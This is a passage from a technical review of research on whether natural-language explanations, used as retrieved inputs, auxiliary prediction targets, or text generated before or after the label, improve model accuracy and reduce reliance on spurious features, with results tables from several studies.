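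Imperfect explanations still worked well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when Hase and Bansal shifted each of the four integers at random by up to 2, and, in another experiment, when they split each explanation into two parts that the model had to find and combine. Explanations of merely similar examples helped much less. With one training sequence per index and new index values at test time, no retrieved explanation was exactly right. Retrieval then beat the baseline by 7.6 points if neighbouring index values had similar integers, and by 4.3 points if they did not. Human explanations are probably closer to this case than to the standard one, since two sentence pairs rarely have the same explanation.

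Training was also fragile. It failed when the retriever and classifier learned together from the start, because neither got a useful training signal until the other was reasonably good. Hase and Bansal had to hold the retriever fixed for the first few passes through the data and start it from Sentence-BERT, a model already trained to compare sentence meanings. Starting from plain RoBERTa was no better than starting from random weights.

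### Can an explanation pick out the causal pair?

The counting task is a good test of whether explanations steer a model away from a spurious feature, because the causal pair and the distractor are equally easy to count.

Hase and Bansal used the perfect retriever here, so bad retrieval can't account for any failure. They varied whether the two pairs agreed half the time or always in training, and whether the explanations listed all four integers, leaving the indicator to select a pair, or only the two that decide the label. The test data stayed the same, with the pairs disagreeing in half of the sequences.

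| Explanation | Pairs agree in half of the training data | Pairs always agree in training |
|---|---|---|
| All four integers | above 99% | about 75% |
| Only the causal pair | about 75% | about 75% |

Only one of the four combinations worked. Explicitly naming the causal integers failed, even when the training data contained many sequences in which the distractor gave the wrong label.

The figure of 75% follows from the test data. Where the two pairs agree, a model that counts either one gets the right label. Where they disagree, suppose the model follows the causal pair a fraction q of the time. Its accuracy is then

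½ × 1 + ½ × q.

A model that always follows the causal pair scores 100%, and one that always follows the distractor scores 50%. A model with no preference between them has a q of ½ and scores 75%.

Hase and Bansal think their models probably answered 1 whenever at least one pair pointed to 1. This rule is right whenever the pairs agree. When they disagree, it always answers 1, which is right half the time, so it scores 75% overall. A model that counts the first pair and ignores the indicator would get the same score. Accuracy doesn't show which rule a model used, but neither rule favours the causal pair over the distractor. A score of 99% requires q to be at least 0.98. Because the test separates the two features, accuracy on it comes close to measuring reliance.

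With all four integers in the explanation, the drop from 99% to 75% comes entirely from the training data. If the pairs always agree, the model can fit the labels without using the indicator, as in the two-feature model. Retrieval still beat the no-explanation baseline in this condition, because the explanations helped the model find the informative integers, but they did not help it choose between the pairs. Full explanations kept working at the intermediate levels of agreement that Hase and Bansal tried.

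The failure of the two-integer explanations is harder to account for when the pairs often disagree. A model that counts the distractor then gets many training labels wrong, so the data favour the intended reading. The intended reading also looks simpler, since the model only has to count the two integers at the end of its input. A person would take those integers as an instruction, but the classifier received them as two more numbers after a separator, in an input already full of numbers, and did not learn from 5,000 examples to treat them differently. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its author would.

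Another of their experiments suggests that more training data might have helped. They added 5 to every integer in the full explanations, an offset that a person would soon notice. With little data, the model struggled to use the altered explanations, but with more, it learned to correct for the offset. They did not report the same test for the two-integer explanations.

A model can therefore fail to learn an interpretation because the training data leave it ambiguous, in which case more of the same data would not help, or because there are too few examples. Hase and Bansal expected models to learn most interpretations during pretraining.

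### No gain on three human datasets

Hase and Bansal then applied the method to e-SNLI and to two relation extraction datasets, SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two marked phrases. For example, a TACRED sentence about a woman's husband has the label "person-spouse". Its explanation is that the word "husband" appears between the two names and the names are close together.

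The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the 95% margin for each difference in points.

| Dataset | Training examples | No retrieval | Retrieval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83 | 85.04 | +0.21 ± 1.00 |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52 | 86.03 | +0.51 ± 0.98 |
| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90 | 87.55 | −0.35 ± 0.92 |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06 | 91.41 | +0.35 ± 0.79 |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21 | 75.73 | +0.52 ± 2.29 |
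| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94 | 76.91 | −0.03 ± 2.24 |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24 | 84.51 | +0.28 ± 0.81 |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51 | 86.14 | +0.63 ± 0.78 |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29 | 88.59 | +0.30 ± 0.71 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Most are positive, so there may be a small benefit, but it is far smaller than the 37-point gain in the counting task. Doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples, without explanations, gained 1.28 points.

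SemEval and TACRED are weak tests because they had only 203 and 169 explanations, respectively, to retrieve from. A shortage of explanations can't account for the result on e-SNLI, which has one for every training example. Hase and Bansal also reran an earlier retrieval method by Zhou and colleagues, with RoBERTa in place of BERT and without access to an example's own explanation. The method scored slightly below the baseline on both TACRED (87.99% against 88.29%) and SemEval (76.46% against 76.94%).

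*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites the counting task as showing that explanations in the input improve retrieval-based RoBERTa models. That holds for the synthetic data but not for these three datasets. More recent models don't clearly do better on e-SNLI. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues added human explanations to randomly chosen examples in the prompts of four language models, and average accuracy went from 72.4% to 72.6%.

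### Six preconditions

From the successes and failures on synthetic data, Hase and Bansal derive six conditions for explanation retrieval to work:

1. The model can infer something useful more easily from the input and explanation together than from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, such as the index, links a new input to the right explanations.
3. Explanations of past examples are relevant to new ones.
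4. The classifier already knows how to interpret the explanations, or can learn it from the data.
5. The classifier is good enough before training of the retriever begins.
6. The retriever is good enough before training of the classifier begins.

They conclude that each of the three human datasets violates at least one condition, but they can't say which. In e-SNLI, the first and third are plausible candidates. One pair has a premise about a baby choosing a guitar to play with and the hypothesis "A blonde baby", and the explanation for the label "neutral" is that not all babies are blonde. A pretrained language model probably has that knowledge already. The explanation also doesn't help with pairs that aren't about hair colour, unless the model learns from it the general point that a hypothesis can add an unsupported detail. But a few thousand labels may teach that just as well.

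Hase and Bansal expected that as language models improve, they would need explanations less as a source of facts, because they store more knowledge, but could make more use of good explanations, because they interpret text better.

### Supplied information or changed reliance?

Retrieved explanations raise accuracy in the counting task mainly by supplying information. With retrieval, the model's answers depend on the causal pair, since it can score 98% only by following that pair in at least 96% of the sequences where the pairs disagree. The explanations identified the integers, but the model learned to prefer the causal pair from the labels, which penalised the distractor in half of the training data. When the labels no longer distinguished the two pairs, the explanations did not compensate.

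Hase and Bansal regard explanations as priors as well as inputs. They point out that a model could learn the integers for each index from labels alone, as the baseline was starting to do with 50,000 examples, and that reading explanations makes this solution easier to find. This fairly describes how the model came to count the right four integers. But the causal-pair experiment shows that such a prior can favor the relevant feature and the spurious one equally.

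Later studies used stronger models, but they also measured task performance without testing whether the models relied on a relevant feature or a spurious one. The explanations' contribution has to be inferred by comparing results from different kinds of input.

Giving a model each example's own explanation has a much larger effect than retrieval. Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, did this for 840 e-SNLI pairs, in both training and testing. Human explanations raised average accuracy across four BERT-family models by 29 points. Explanations from GPT-4o mini, which was told not to hint at the label, raised it by at most 19. The training sets were small, so these models had more room to improve than Hase and Bansal's. Most human explanations in e-SNLI also give the label away, which probably accounts for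 a large part of the 29 points. Feedback on the current question has a similar advantage. *MemoryBench* (2025) reports that such feedback improves a language model system's answer to that question on most datasets, but this does not show that the system can apply the feedback to a different question.

*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored corrections carry over to related questions. Each stored item contains a question, the corrected answer and a supporting passage. For a new question, the PatchRAG system ranks the items by similarity, weighting the stored question and the passage equally, and adds the best matches to the prompt of Llama-3 8B. Adding corrections for paraphrases of the test questions raised the average score on three question-answering benchmarks from 52.6 to 62.3, compared with a rise from 52.5 to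 57.3 for a method that retrains the model.

The gain disappeared when the feedback did not state the answer. The three scores averaged 52.6 before the corrections arrived. With the same automatically retrieved passages, the average was 61.1 when the feedback gave correct answers, 49.2 when it left the answer blank, and 50.7 when it only implied the answer in a long explanation. So the system improved because it could look up an answer to a reworded version of the same question. The experiment also supports the second precondition. Paraphrases share few words, and when PatchRAG used a retriever that matches keywords, the gain fell from 9.7 points to 1.3.

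In *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), supplied answers cannot account for the improvement. Annotators explained between 4 and 11 of a model's typical mistakes and rewrote each explanation until the model corrected its answer after reading it. This addresses the fourth precondition by keeping only explanations the model can use. GPT-4o mini then condensed them into a short text placed before every test question, so the method uses a global set and needs no retrieval. Across 11 models and three benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of about 7.4 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting (the paper prints 8.95, which does not match its figures for the individual benchmarks). A summary of the correct solutions to the same mistakes lowered accuracy by 0.67 points, and the unsummarized explanations lowered it by 2.04.

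The gain was 12 points on a benchmark that checks whether a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, but only 1.6 on school mathematics. The explanations may therefore have helped mostly by clarifying what the task required. There is some evidence of a more general effect. Avsian and colleagues gave a model with 7 billion parameters summaries written for one benchmark of counterfactual reasoning and tested it on another. With the summary still in the prompt, its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.4 points.

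## Explanations predicted as an extra output: reinforcement learning agents

A year after Hase and Bansal set explanation targets aside, *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reported large gains from such targets in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. One experiment used confounded features, so it tests which features the agent relies on as well as how well it performs.

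### The odd-one-out tasks

The agent moves around a room with four objects. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and 0 for any other choice. In the 2D version, objects differ in colour, shape, texture and position. In the 3D version, size replaces shape, and the agent sees only part of the room at a time, so it often has to compare an object with others it remembers.

One of the four objects is unique along one dimension, and along every other dimension each value is shared by two objects. Suppose one object is green and three are purple, while two are triangles and two are pentagons. An agent that has seen only three of them may have seen just one triangle and mistake it for the odd one out. The agent has to compare all four objects on every dimension, and it cannot tell from the reward which dimension mattered.

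During training, the agent also learns to output two kinds of sentence. A *property explanation* describes the object the agent is next to, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A *reward explanation* comes after the choice and gives the reason it was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong choice, the explanation lists the features the object shares with others.

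The environment generated these sentences from templates, so they are more accurate and uniform than human explanations would be. Property explanations also fit the term only loosely, because they describe an object without giving a reason for anything. Lampinen and colleagues count them as explanations because they pick out properties relevant to the task.

### One memory, separate outputs

An image encoder passes what the agent sees to a memory, which produces a vector of 512 numbers at each step. Several small output networks, called heads, read this vector. The policy head chooses the next action, the value head estimates future reward, and the explanation head generates the sentence word by word. Training minimises

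L = L_RL + λ L_explanation,

where L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and L_explanation penalises wrong words. The weight λ is only 0.033 in the main experiments.

The policy head never receives the explanation, so learning to predict explanations can change the agent's behaviour only through the shared encoder and memory. The agent needs no explanation at test time.

Agents trained with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time in 2D and 92.7% in 3D. Without explanations, the figures were 61.9% and 29.5%, and choosing at random would give 25%. These are averages over five training runs in 2D and three in 3D, each with a different random seed.

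Without explanations, the 2D agents learned to find an object with a unique position, partly learned to use colour, and made almost no progress on the harder features, shape and texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made only position and colour relevant, agents without explanations learned just as fast as those with them. Explanations therefore helped agents learn the harder features, which they otherwise neglected in favour of the easy ones.

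### The confounding experiment

In the confounded version of the 2D task, one object differs in colour, shape and texture from the other three, which match each other on all of these dimensions. The agent can earn every reward by looking for the unique colour, shape or texture alone. At test, one object has a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth has no unique feature. The agent's choice shows which dimension it follows.

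Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents without explanations and others with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. They ran three seeds per condition.

| Dimension | Agents without explanations that chose by it | Agents trained to explain it that chose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Three seeds are few, but the differences are much larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 7.6 points. The test comes close to measuring reliance directly, but it doesn't show whether the other dimensions still have some influence, because it records only which one the agent follows when they conflict.

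The reward cannot have caused these differences, since it is the same whichever dimension the agent uses. The explanations provide the extra information, because feature values recombine across episodes. The target might be a red triangle among blue squares in one episode and a green triangle among red circles in the next. The object with the unique shape always has the unique colour too, but triangles are not tied to any particular colour. The environment has 11 shapes, so if it pairs them with colours at random, an explanation head that received only an object's colour would predict the right shape about one time in eleven. The head can do better only if the encoder and memory represent shape.

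A vaguer explanation, such as "Correct because of its shape", would be the same after every correct choice, so it would be as uninformative as the constant explanation "because of the bird" in the two-feature model.

This explains why the memory represents shape, but not why the policy uses it. The shared vector has ample room for both features, so training must have favoured reusing the explained one. This may be due to the order of learning. In the basic 2D tasks, the explanation loss fell substantially before the agents mastered the task, so the policy probably learned to use a feature that the memory already represented. Agents trained to explain texture still failed to follow it in about 14% of tests, so the reuse was incomplete.

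Having information about a feature in memory is probably not enough to make an agent rely on it. All the 2D agents also had a head that reconstructed the image, which requires information about shape and texture, yet without explanations they mostly relied on colour. Predicting an explanation about shape, unlike reconstructing the image, singles out one feature and requires the agent to represent it in a form that maps easily to a word.

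Property and reward explanations both mentioned the chosen dimension, and Lampinen and colleagues did not test them separately in this experiment. So the agents may have learned from the stated reasons, or just from repeatedly naming the shape of nearby objects.

### Learning which feature matters

In the confounding experiment, each agent learned to follow one dimension permanently. In another experiment, agents had to find out which dimension mattered in each episode. An episode had four trials, and an agent earned a reward only for choosing the object that was unique along that episode's hidden dimension. In each of the first three trials, the agent could use a "magic wand" once to change the colour, shape or texture of an object, then choose an object and see whether it got a reward. In the fourth trial, which was worth ten times as much, the agent had no wand, and a different object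 was unique along each dimension.

On the easy levels, all four objects started out alike, so the agent could make one unique by changing it and then choose it. On the hard levels, features came in pairs. Changing one object made its former partner unique, and the agent had to choose the partner.

| Level | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

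These are averages over four seeds. The reward explanations in training named the hidden dimension, which is a lot of help. But the agents had none at test, so they had to infer the dimension from their own experiments. Learning to predict explanations had taught them a procedure for deciding which feature to follow.

Agents needed reward explanations to learn the hard levels, and those trained only on property explanations did not learn them at all. In the basic 2D task, either kind was enough. In 3D, property explanations helped more, possibly because naming an object's features made them easier to remember.

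### Is it just extra training signal?

Any extra prediction task gives a network more to learn from, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. In these controls, they measured how well agents learned the tasks, not which confounded feature the agents followed.

- **Irrelevant explanations.** Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations had no benefit.
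- **Explanations unrelated to behaviour.** Some agents received sentences that could have occurred in the current room, but at random moments, regardless of what the agent was doing. These agents eventually did about as well as the others on the basic task, but learned more slowly. On the experimentation tasks they learned nothing. Part of the problem may be that such sentences are harder to predict, because the agent cannot tell which object the next one will describe.
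- **Image reconstruction.** Reconstructing the image provides far more information at every step than a short sentence does. It was not enough for agents without explanations to learn the full 2D task, and removing it did not noticeably harm agents with explanations.
- **Practice with the properties.** In half of their episodes, some agents received an instruction such as "red" and had to choose the matching object. They learned the odd-one-out task no better than agents without this practice.

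The last result is a little surprising, because those agents were rewarded for recognising the same properties that property explanations name. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better because they come during the task in which the properties matter.

### Explanations as inputs to the same agents

In an appendix, Lampinen and colleagues compared agents that received explanations as inputs, agents that learned to predict them, and agents that did both. Predicting alone worked best. Agents that also received the explanations as inputs did worse, presumably because an agent can copy a sentence from input to output without learning anything about the task.

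The caption for this comparison is unclear about whether explanations helped agents that received them as input but did not predict them. It calls inputs "not beneficial" but adds in brackets that they perform better than no explanations. The bracket probably lacks a "no" before "better", since the appendix text also calls inputs not beneficial and the main text calls them not helpful. A poster by Lampinen and colleagues also lists input explanations as "worse". On either reading, agents did better when they predicted explanations than when they only received them. The input conditions had three seeds each.

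Reward explanations are at a disadvantage as inputs because they arrive after the choice, too late to improve it, but as targets they can still change the network for future episodes. Timing does not explain the disadvantage for property explanations, which arrive before the choice and name exactly the features that agents find hard to learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore an input more easily than a target. They did not report results for explanations as inputs in the confounding experiment, so the comparison covers performance but not reliance.

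### Why targets worked here

Hase and Bansal's counting task is well suited to explanations as inputs because the explanation supplies integers that the sequence does not identify. In the odd-one-out tasks, everything the agent needs is visible in the room. The difficulty is learning which features to extract and compare, and predicting explanations trains the network to extract them.

The inputs also differed, because Hase and Bansal's model retrieved explanations of other examples, whereas the agents received explanations of their current situation. The agents also started with no knowledge of language or objects. A pretrained language model may already represent the features that an explanation mentions, so learning to output the explanation may add less.

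Another possible reason is that rewards are sparse, so an agent has more to gain from any extra signal than a classifier with a label for every example. A follow-up, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), suggests that sparse rewards are not necessary for the confounding result. Its agents learned only by imitating the recorded actions of a hand-designed expert, which gave them a correct action to predict at every step, and they again followed the dimension they had learned to explain. An overlapping team ran this replication in the same environment, so it extends the finding to another kind of training but not to another task.

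The studies that found no benefit from explanation targets measured task performance, which may not reveal a change in what an agent relies on, like the one in the confounding experiment.

In Hase and Bansal's test with conflicting features, explanations that named only the causal integers did not make the model rely on those integers over the alternative. The agents' explanations also named only one feature, but they did change what the agents relied on. Because the two experiments differ in task, model and amount of training as well as in the role of the explanation, this contrast cannot show that using explanations as targets is generally better at changing reliance.

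### Later work on explanation heads and robots

More recent studies use explanation targets on harder tasks, but they measure success rather than which of several confounded features an agent uses. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with an extra head that predicts a templated description of the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. In a comparison on 60 grid-world tasks, with ten seeds each, this agent outperformed the same agent without the head on all 15 medium-difficulty tasks and about 40% of the hard ones. Both agents solved the easiest tasks and failed the hardest.

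The content of the description also mattered here. Nasir and colleagues looked closely at one medium-difficulty task, where predicting only the goal and subgoal helped little but predicting only the position and last action worked well. The goal and subgoal are closer to the reasons a person would give for an action, so much of the benefit may come from learning to keep track of the situation.

Results from robot policies built on pretrained models give less support to a separate explanation task. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, trained a robot model on actions and on written reasoning about plans, movements and object locations. When half of each training batch taught reasoning and the other half actions, success on a set of simulated tasks rose by only 1.9 points. Training on reasoning first and actions afterwards raised it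 by 5.4 points. They suspect that with simultaneous training, the model learns to predict actions and reasoning with largely separate parameters, and settles on a poor way of choosing actions before it has good features for reasoning. This fits the order of learning in the odd-one-out agents, which learned the explanations first although their training didn't impose that order.

Giving the model the reasoning as an input during training, without requiring the model to predict it, gained 2.9 points. Among the methods that used no reasoning at test time, the best one used reasoning during training as both an input and a prediction target. The model learned to write the reasoning and then act on it, and because some training examples left the reasoning out, it also learned to act without it.

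The form of the target can matter more than the choice between target and input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost*, gave a robot policy model-written rationales for handling a bottle and measured success over 100 attempts:

| Use of the rationales | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| As a text input | 71% |
| As text to predict | 74% |
| As one vector to match for the whole task | 85% |
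| As a separate vector to match for each phase | 90% |

In the last two conditions, training pushed the policy's internal representations towards a numerical encoding of the rationale. With 100 attempts, the three-point difference between the input and text-target conditions could easily be due to chance. Matching an encoding of the plain instruction instead of the rationale lowered success to 58%, so the content of the target mattered. The version with a separate vector for each phase also did best on two other tasks, where success rose from 45% to 54% and from 20% to 26%.

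Leaving out explanations at test time can also lower performance. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, trained a language model to steer a simulated robot that arranges blocks. On five kinds of arrangement absent from training, a model that had learned only to imitate an expert's instructions succeeded 31.6% of the time on average. Adding the expert's reasoning as a training target raised this to about 34%, whether the reasoning came first or was mixed in. A model also trained with reinforcement learning reached 39.9% when it wrote out its reasoning before each instruction at test time. Without the written reasoning, the same model fell to 35.6%, although part of that drop may come from making it act in a way it had not practised.

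## Explanations written before or after the answer: fine-tuned language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each from all the text before it. If fine-tuning teaches it to output both a label and an explanation, their order determines whether the explanation can take part in computing the label. For an input x, label y and explanation e, the two orders are

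label first: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

explanation first: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e).

When the model writes the label before the explanation, cutting off the explanation at test time would not change the answer. Explanations can therefore affect answers only during training, through the weights that both outputs share, as in the agents with separate explanation heads.

When the explanation comes first, the model can also use it to compute the answer. For example, after writing that a blond child would not have brown hair, it can easily infer "contradiction". But the premise and hypothesis are still in its context, so it may instead base the label on a telltale word in the hypothesis and write an explanation to match.

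### Both orders on e-SNLI

e-SNLI has been the main source of free-text explanations for both designs. Camburu and colleagues showed annotators the correct labels and required each explanation to use at least half of the highlighted words. The instructions asked for sentences that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." The 6,325 annotators wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. About 11% closely matched an empty template, such as "just because" followed by the premise and "doesn't mean" followed by the hypothesis, and had to be rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, the error rate was still almost 10%.

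In the label-first design, a classifier and an explanation generator both receive the same vector of features from the sentence pair, and the generator also receives the label as its first word. This network averaged 83.96% accuracy over five runs, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. Among the test pairs it labelled correctly, only about 35% of its explanations were correct.

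In the explanation-first design, one network writes the explanation and another predicts the label from the explanation alone. Accuracy fell to 81.71% in the better of two versions, but 64% of the explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that when this model's label was correct, one could be more confident that it was correct for the right reasons.

Hiding the input forces the label to depend on the explanation, but it can also remove necessary information. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) trained a model to answer commonsense questions from human explanations and the answer choices. Accuracy was 68.6% without the question and 80.8% with it. On e-SNLI, where annotators had to write self-contained explanations, adding the sentence pair raised accuracy by only one point.

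Explanations did not clearly improve the label-first model on unfamiliar data either. Without further training, they raised its accuracy by 0.27 points on one other inference dataset and 0.16 on another, both less than the variation between runs. But they did change the shared features. When Camburu and colleagues reused these features for ten other language tasks, the version trained with explanations did significantly better than the ordinary one on four and worse on one. A version trained to reproduce the input sentences instead of explanations did worse than the ordinary one on six and better on two. None of these tests used examples where a known shortcut leads to the wrong answer, so they could not show whether explanations changed what the model relied on.

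### Explanation first, with a perfect spurious cue

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on 500 positive examples that all had a spurious cue and 500 negative examples that all lacked it. The 500 test examples came from the original data, where this link between cue and label was absent.

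They used four cues: a long input, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two groups that an algorithm had formed by sorting the inputs by meaning. One model learned to output only the label, while the other learned to write a human explanation and then the label. At test time, the second model wrote its own explanation before the label.

The four tasks were choosing the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), checking a factual claim (CREAK), deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis (e-SNLI, reduced to yes or no) and detecting offensive posts (SBIC). The table gives accuracy in per cent and the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue. The cue columns are averages over the four cues.

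| Dataset | No cue, labels only | No cue, explanations | Cue, labels only | Cue, explanations | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.540 | 0.232 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.494 | 0.179 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 70.8 | 0.372 | 0.287 |

(For SBIC, the averages here come from the results for the individual cues. The paper prints 67.9 and 70.4 for accuracy and 0.363 and 0.161 for correlation, which do not match those results.)

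The correlation only approximates reliance as defined earlier, because inputs with and without the cue also differ in other ways. If half of the test inputs have the cue and the model answers "yes" to half of all test inputs, the correlation equals the share of "yes" answers on inputs with the cue minus the share on inputs without it. On e-SNLI, explanations would then have reduced this difference from about 49 percentage points to about 18.

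The benefit of explanations varied widely by cue. On e-SNLI, the grouping by meaning lowered the label-only model's accuracy to 70.6%, but the model with explanations scored 89.2%, as high as without any cue. With input length as the cue, explanations raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 76.2%. On SBIC, the length cue left both models close to guessing, at 50.4% and 53.4%.

As in the odd-one-out tasks, explanations can help because they contain information that the cue does not. For example, a model cannot work out that snowsuits are too thick for hot weather from just the length of the input or the tense of a verb. To write that explanation, it has to represent the content, and it can then base its answer on that representation or on the written explanation. Ludan and colleagues' main experiments do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

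When no cue was present, explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets. The loss averaged 1.75 points for the largest GPT-3 model but 13.2 points for the smallest, Ada. With a cue, the largest model gained 6.85 points from explanations and Ada gained 1.78. The predictions of two much smaller models, BART-base and T5-base, became less correlated with the cue but no more accurate. These models probably stopped following the cue without learning to write explanations good enough to answer from.

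Ludan and colleagues also weakened the correlation between one cue and the e-SNLI labels. Explanations improved accuracy only when this correlation was above about 0.8 in the training data. When it is weaker, more training examples contradict the shortcut, so training on labels alone does more to reduce the model's reliance on the cue.

### Does the content of the explanations matter?

Ludan and colleagues tested whether explanations have to fit their inputs by swapping them among training examples with the same label. Across CREAK and e-SNLI, the swapped explanations raised accuracy by 2.85 points over labels alone, compared with 10.25 for the originals. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore depended on the explanation being about the input.

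Real explanations reduced the correlation between predictions and the cue more than swapped ones did, when the sign of the correlation is ignored. The average is 0.25 on CREAK and 0.19 on e-SNLI for real explanations, 0.40 and 0.34 for swapped explanations, and 0.57 and 0.43 for labels alone. With signs included, the CREAK average is lower for swapped explanations (0.116) than for real ones (0.253), because it combines two positive values with one of −0.427. A strong negative correlation still means that predictions vary with the cue.

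The e-SNLI part of this comparison is less certain than the rest. With the present-tense cue, the label-only model scores 76.0% in the main results and 85.8% here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Explanations written by a model also helped, though less than human ones. Given ten human examples and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote explanations for the rest of the training data. Fine-tuning on these raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. The model could already produce relevant reasons, so part of the benefit probably came from training it to use knowledge it already had, which training on labels alone did not do.

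### Answer first, with natural shortcuts

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) obtained less favourable results when the label came before the explanation. They fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on SNLI and on a commonsense question dataset, using 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For the models trained with explanations, each example appeared twice in the training data, once with the label alone and once with the label followed by a human explanation.

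Ross and colleagues looked for words already associated with particular labels in the training data, rather than planting cues. They then collected test examples in which those words appeared with a different label. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on these hard SNLI examples when training included explanations.

| Model | 1,000 training examples | 50,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|
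| BART-base (140 million parameters) | +1.4 | −2.3 |
| T5-base (220 million) | little change | −2.6 |
| GPT2-medium (345 million) | +3.6 | −1.4 |
| BART-large (400 million) | +2.0 | little change |
| T5-large (770 million) | little change | little change |
| GPT2-large (774 million) | +3.6 | −2.0 |

Explanations tended to help when data were scarce and to hurt when they were plentiful. Larger models within a family generally did better with explanations than smaller ones. But on HANS, a test set for shortcuts based on sentence structure, explanations raised GPT2-large's accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points at every training size, although the baseline was only 53–55%. They lowered T5-base's accuracy by 2.2 to 4.6 points at every size except the largest.

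Results on the commonsense dataset were more mixed, and most gains on hard questions were about the size of the standard error. The dataset had only 43 words or other features significantly linked to the answer, compared with 3,496 in SNLI, so there was less reliance on shortcuts to remove.

The content of the explanations mattered here too. With 1,000 SNLI examples, real explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard set by 2.0 points, while shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5. On the commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's overall accuracy by 2.2 points. Explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and shortening the explanations to the same maximum length did not eliminate the drop. So a true explanation can still be a poor training target. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations of the right answer work better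 because their subject is more closely related to the label.

### Why the two studies disagree

The order of label and explanation may explain why the two studies' results differ. Ludan and colleagues' model could compute its answer from the explanation, but Ross and colleagues' models could not. The label-only copies in Ross and colleagues' training data also repeatedly trained those models to answer without an explanation.

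But the studies differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. Ludan and colleagues used 1,000 training examples, and the cue predicted the label in all of them. Natural shortcuts fail in some training examples, and a larger dataset contains more of these. Without explanations, BART-base's accuracy on the hard set rose from 56.9% to 80.7% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With that much data, an explanation target has fewer errors to correct, but learning it still uses model capacity that could go toward predicting the label.

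The two studies' results are fairly consistent where their conditions overlap. In both, explanations helped more with larger models, and Ross and colleagues saw gains mostly with about as much data as Ludan and colleagues used. Neither study varied the order of explanation and answer while keeping everything else the same, so the better results with explanations first can't be attributed to order alone.

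In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same two models with each explanation placed once before the answer and once after it. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and read images and text. One dataset was a version of e-SNLI in which a photograph replaces the premise. For that dataset, Liang and colleagues replaced the human explanations with ones written by Qwen-VL, one of the two models, because they considered the human explanations too loosely connected to the labels.

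After fine-tuning, both models scored higher when they answered before explaining than when they explained first, by 1 to 5 F1 points depending on the label. Liang and colleagues did not add a spurious cue, so the result does not show which order would make the models rely less on one.

### Association between label and explanation

When the answer comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it, but both might still come from the same considerations. Wiegreffe and colleagues developed two tests of whether they do in T5, which wrote a label and then an explanation.

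Wiegreffe and colleagues' *robustness equivalence* test adds increasing amounts of random noise to the numerical representation of the input. If the noise degrades the label but not the explanation, or the reverse, the model probably produces them separately. They measured an explanation's quality by how much it helped another model predict the correct label. On one set of commonsense questions, label accuracy fell most steeply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality reached its lowest point at 20. Labels and explanations therefore degraded at similar noise levels, and the e-SNLI results led to the same conclusion.

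*Feature importance agreement* uses gradients to find the input words that matter most to the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. They then masked the words that mattered most to the explanation and measured label accuracy. Masking important words lowered explanation quality and label accuracy more than masking random words did.

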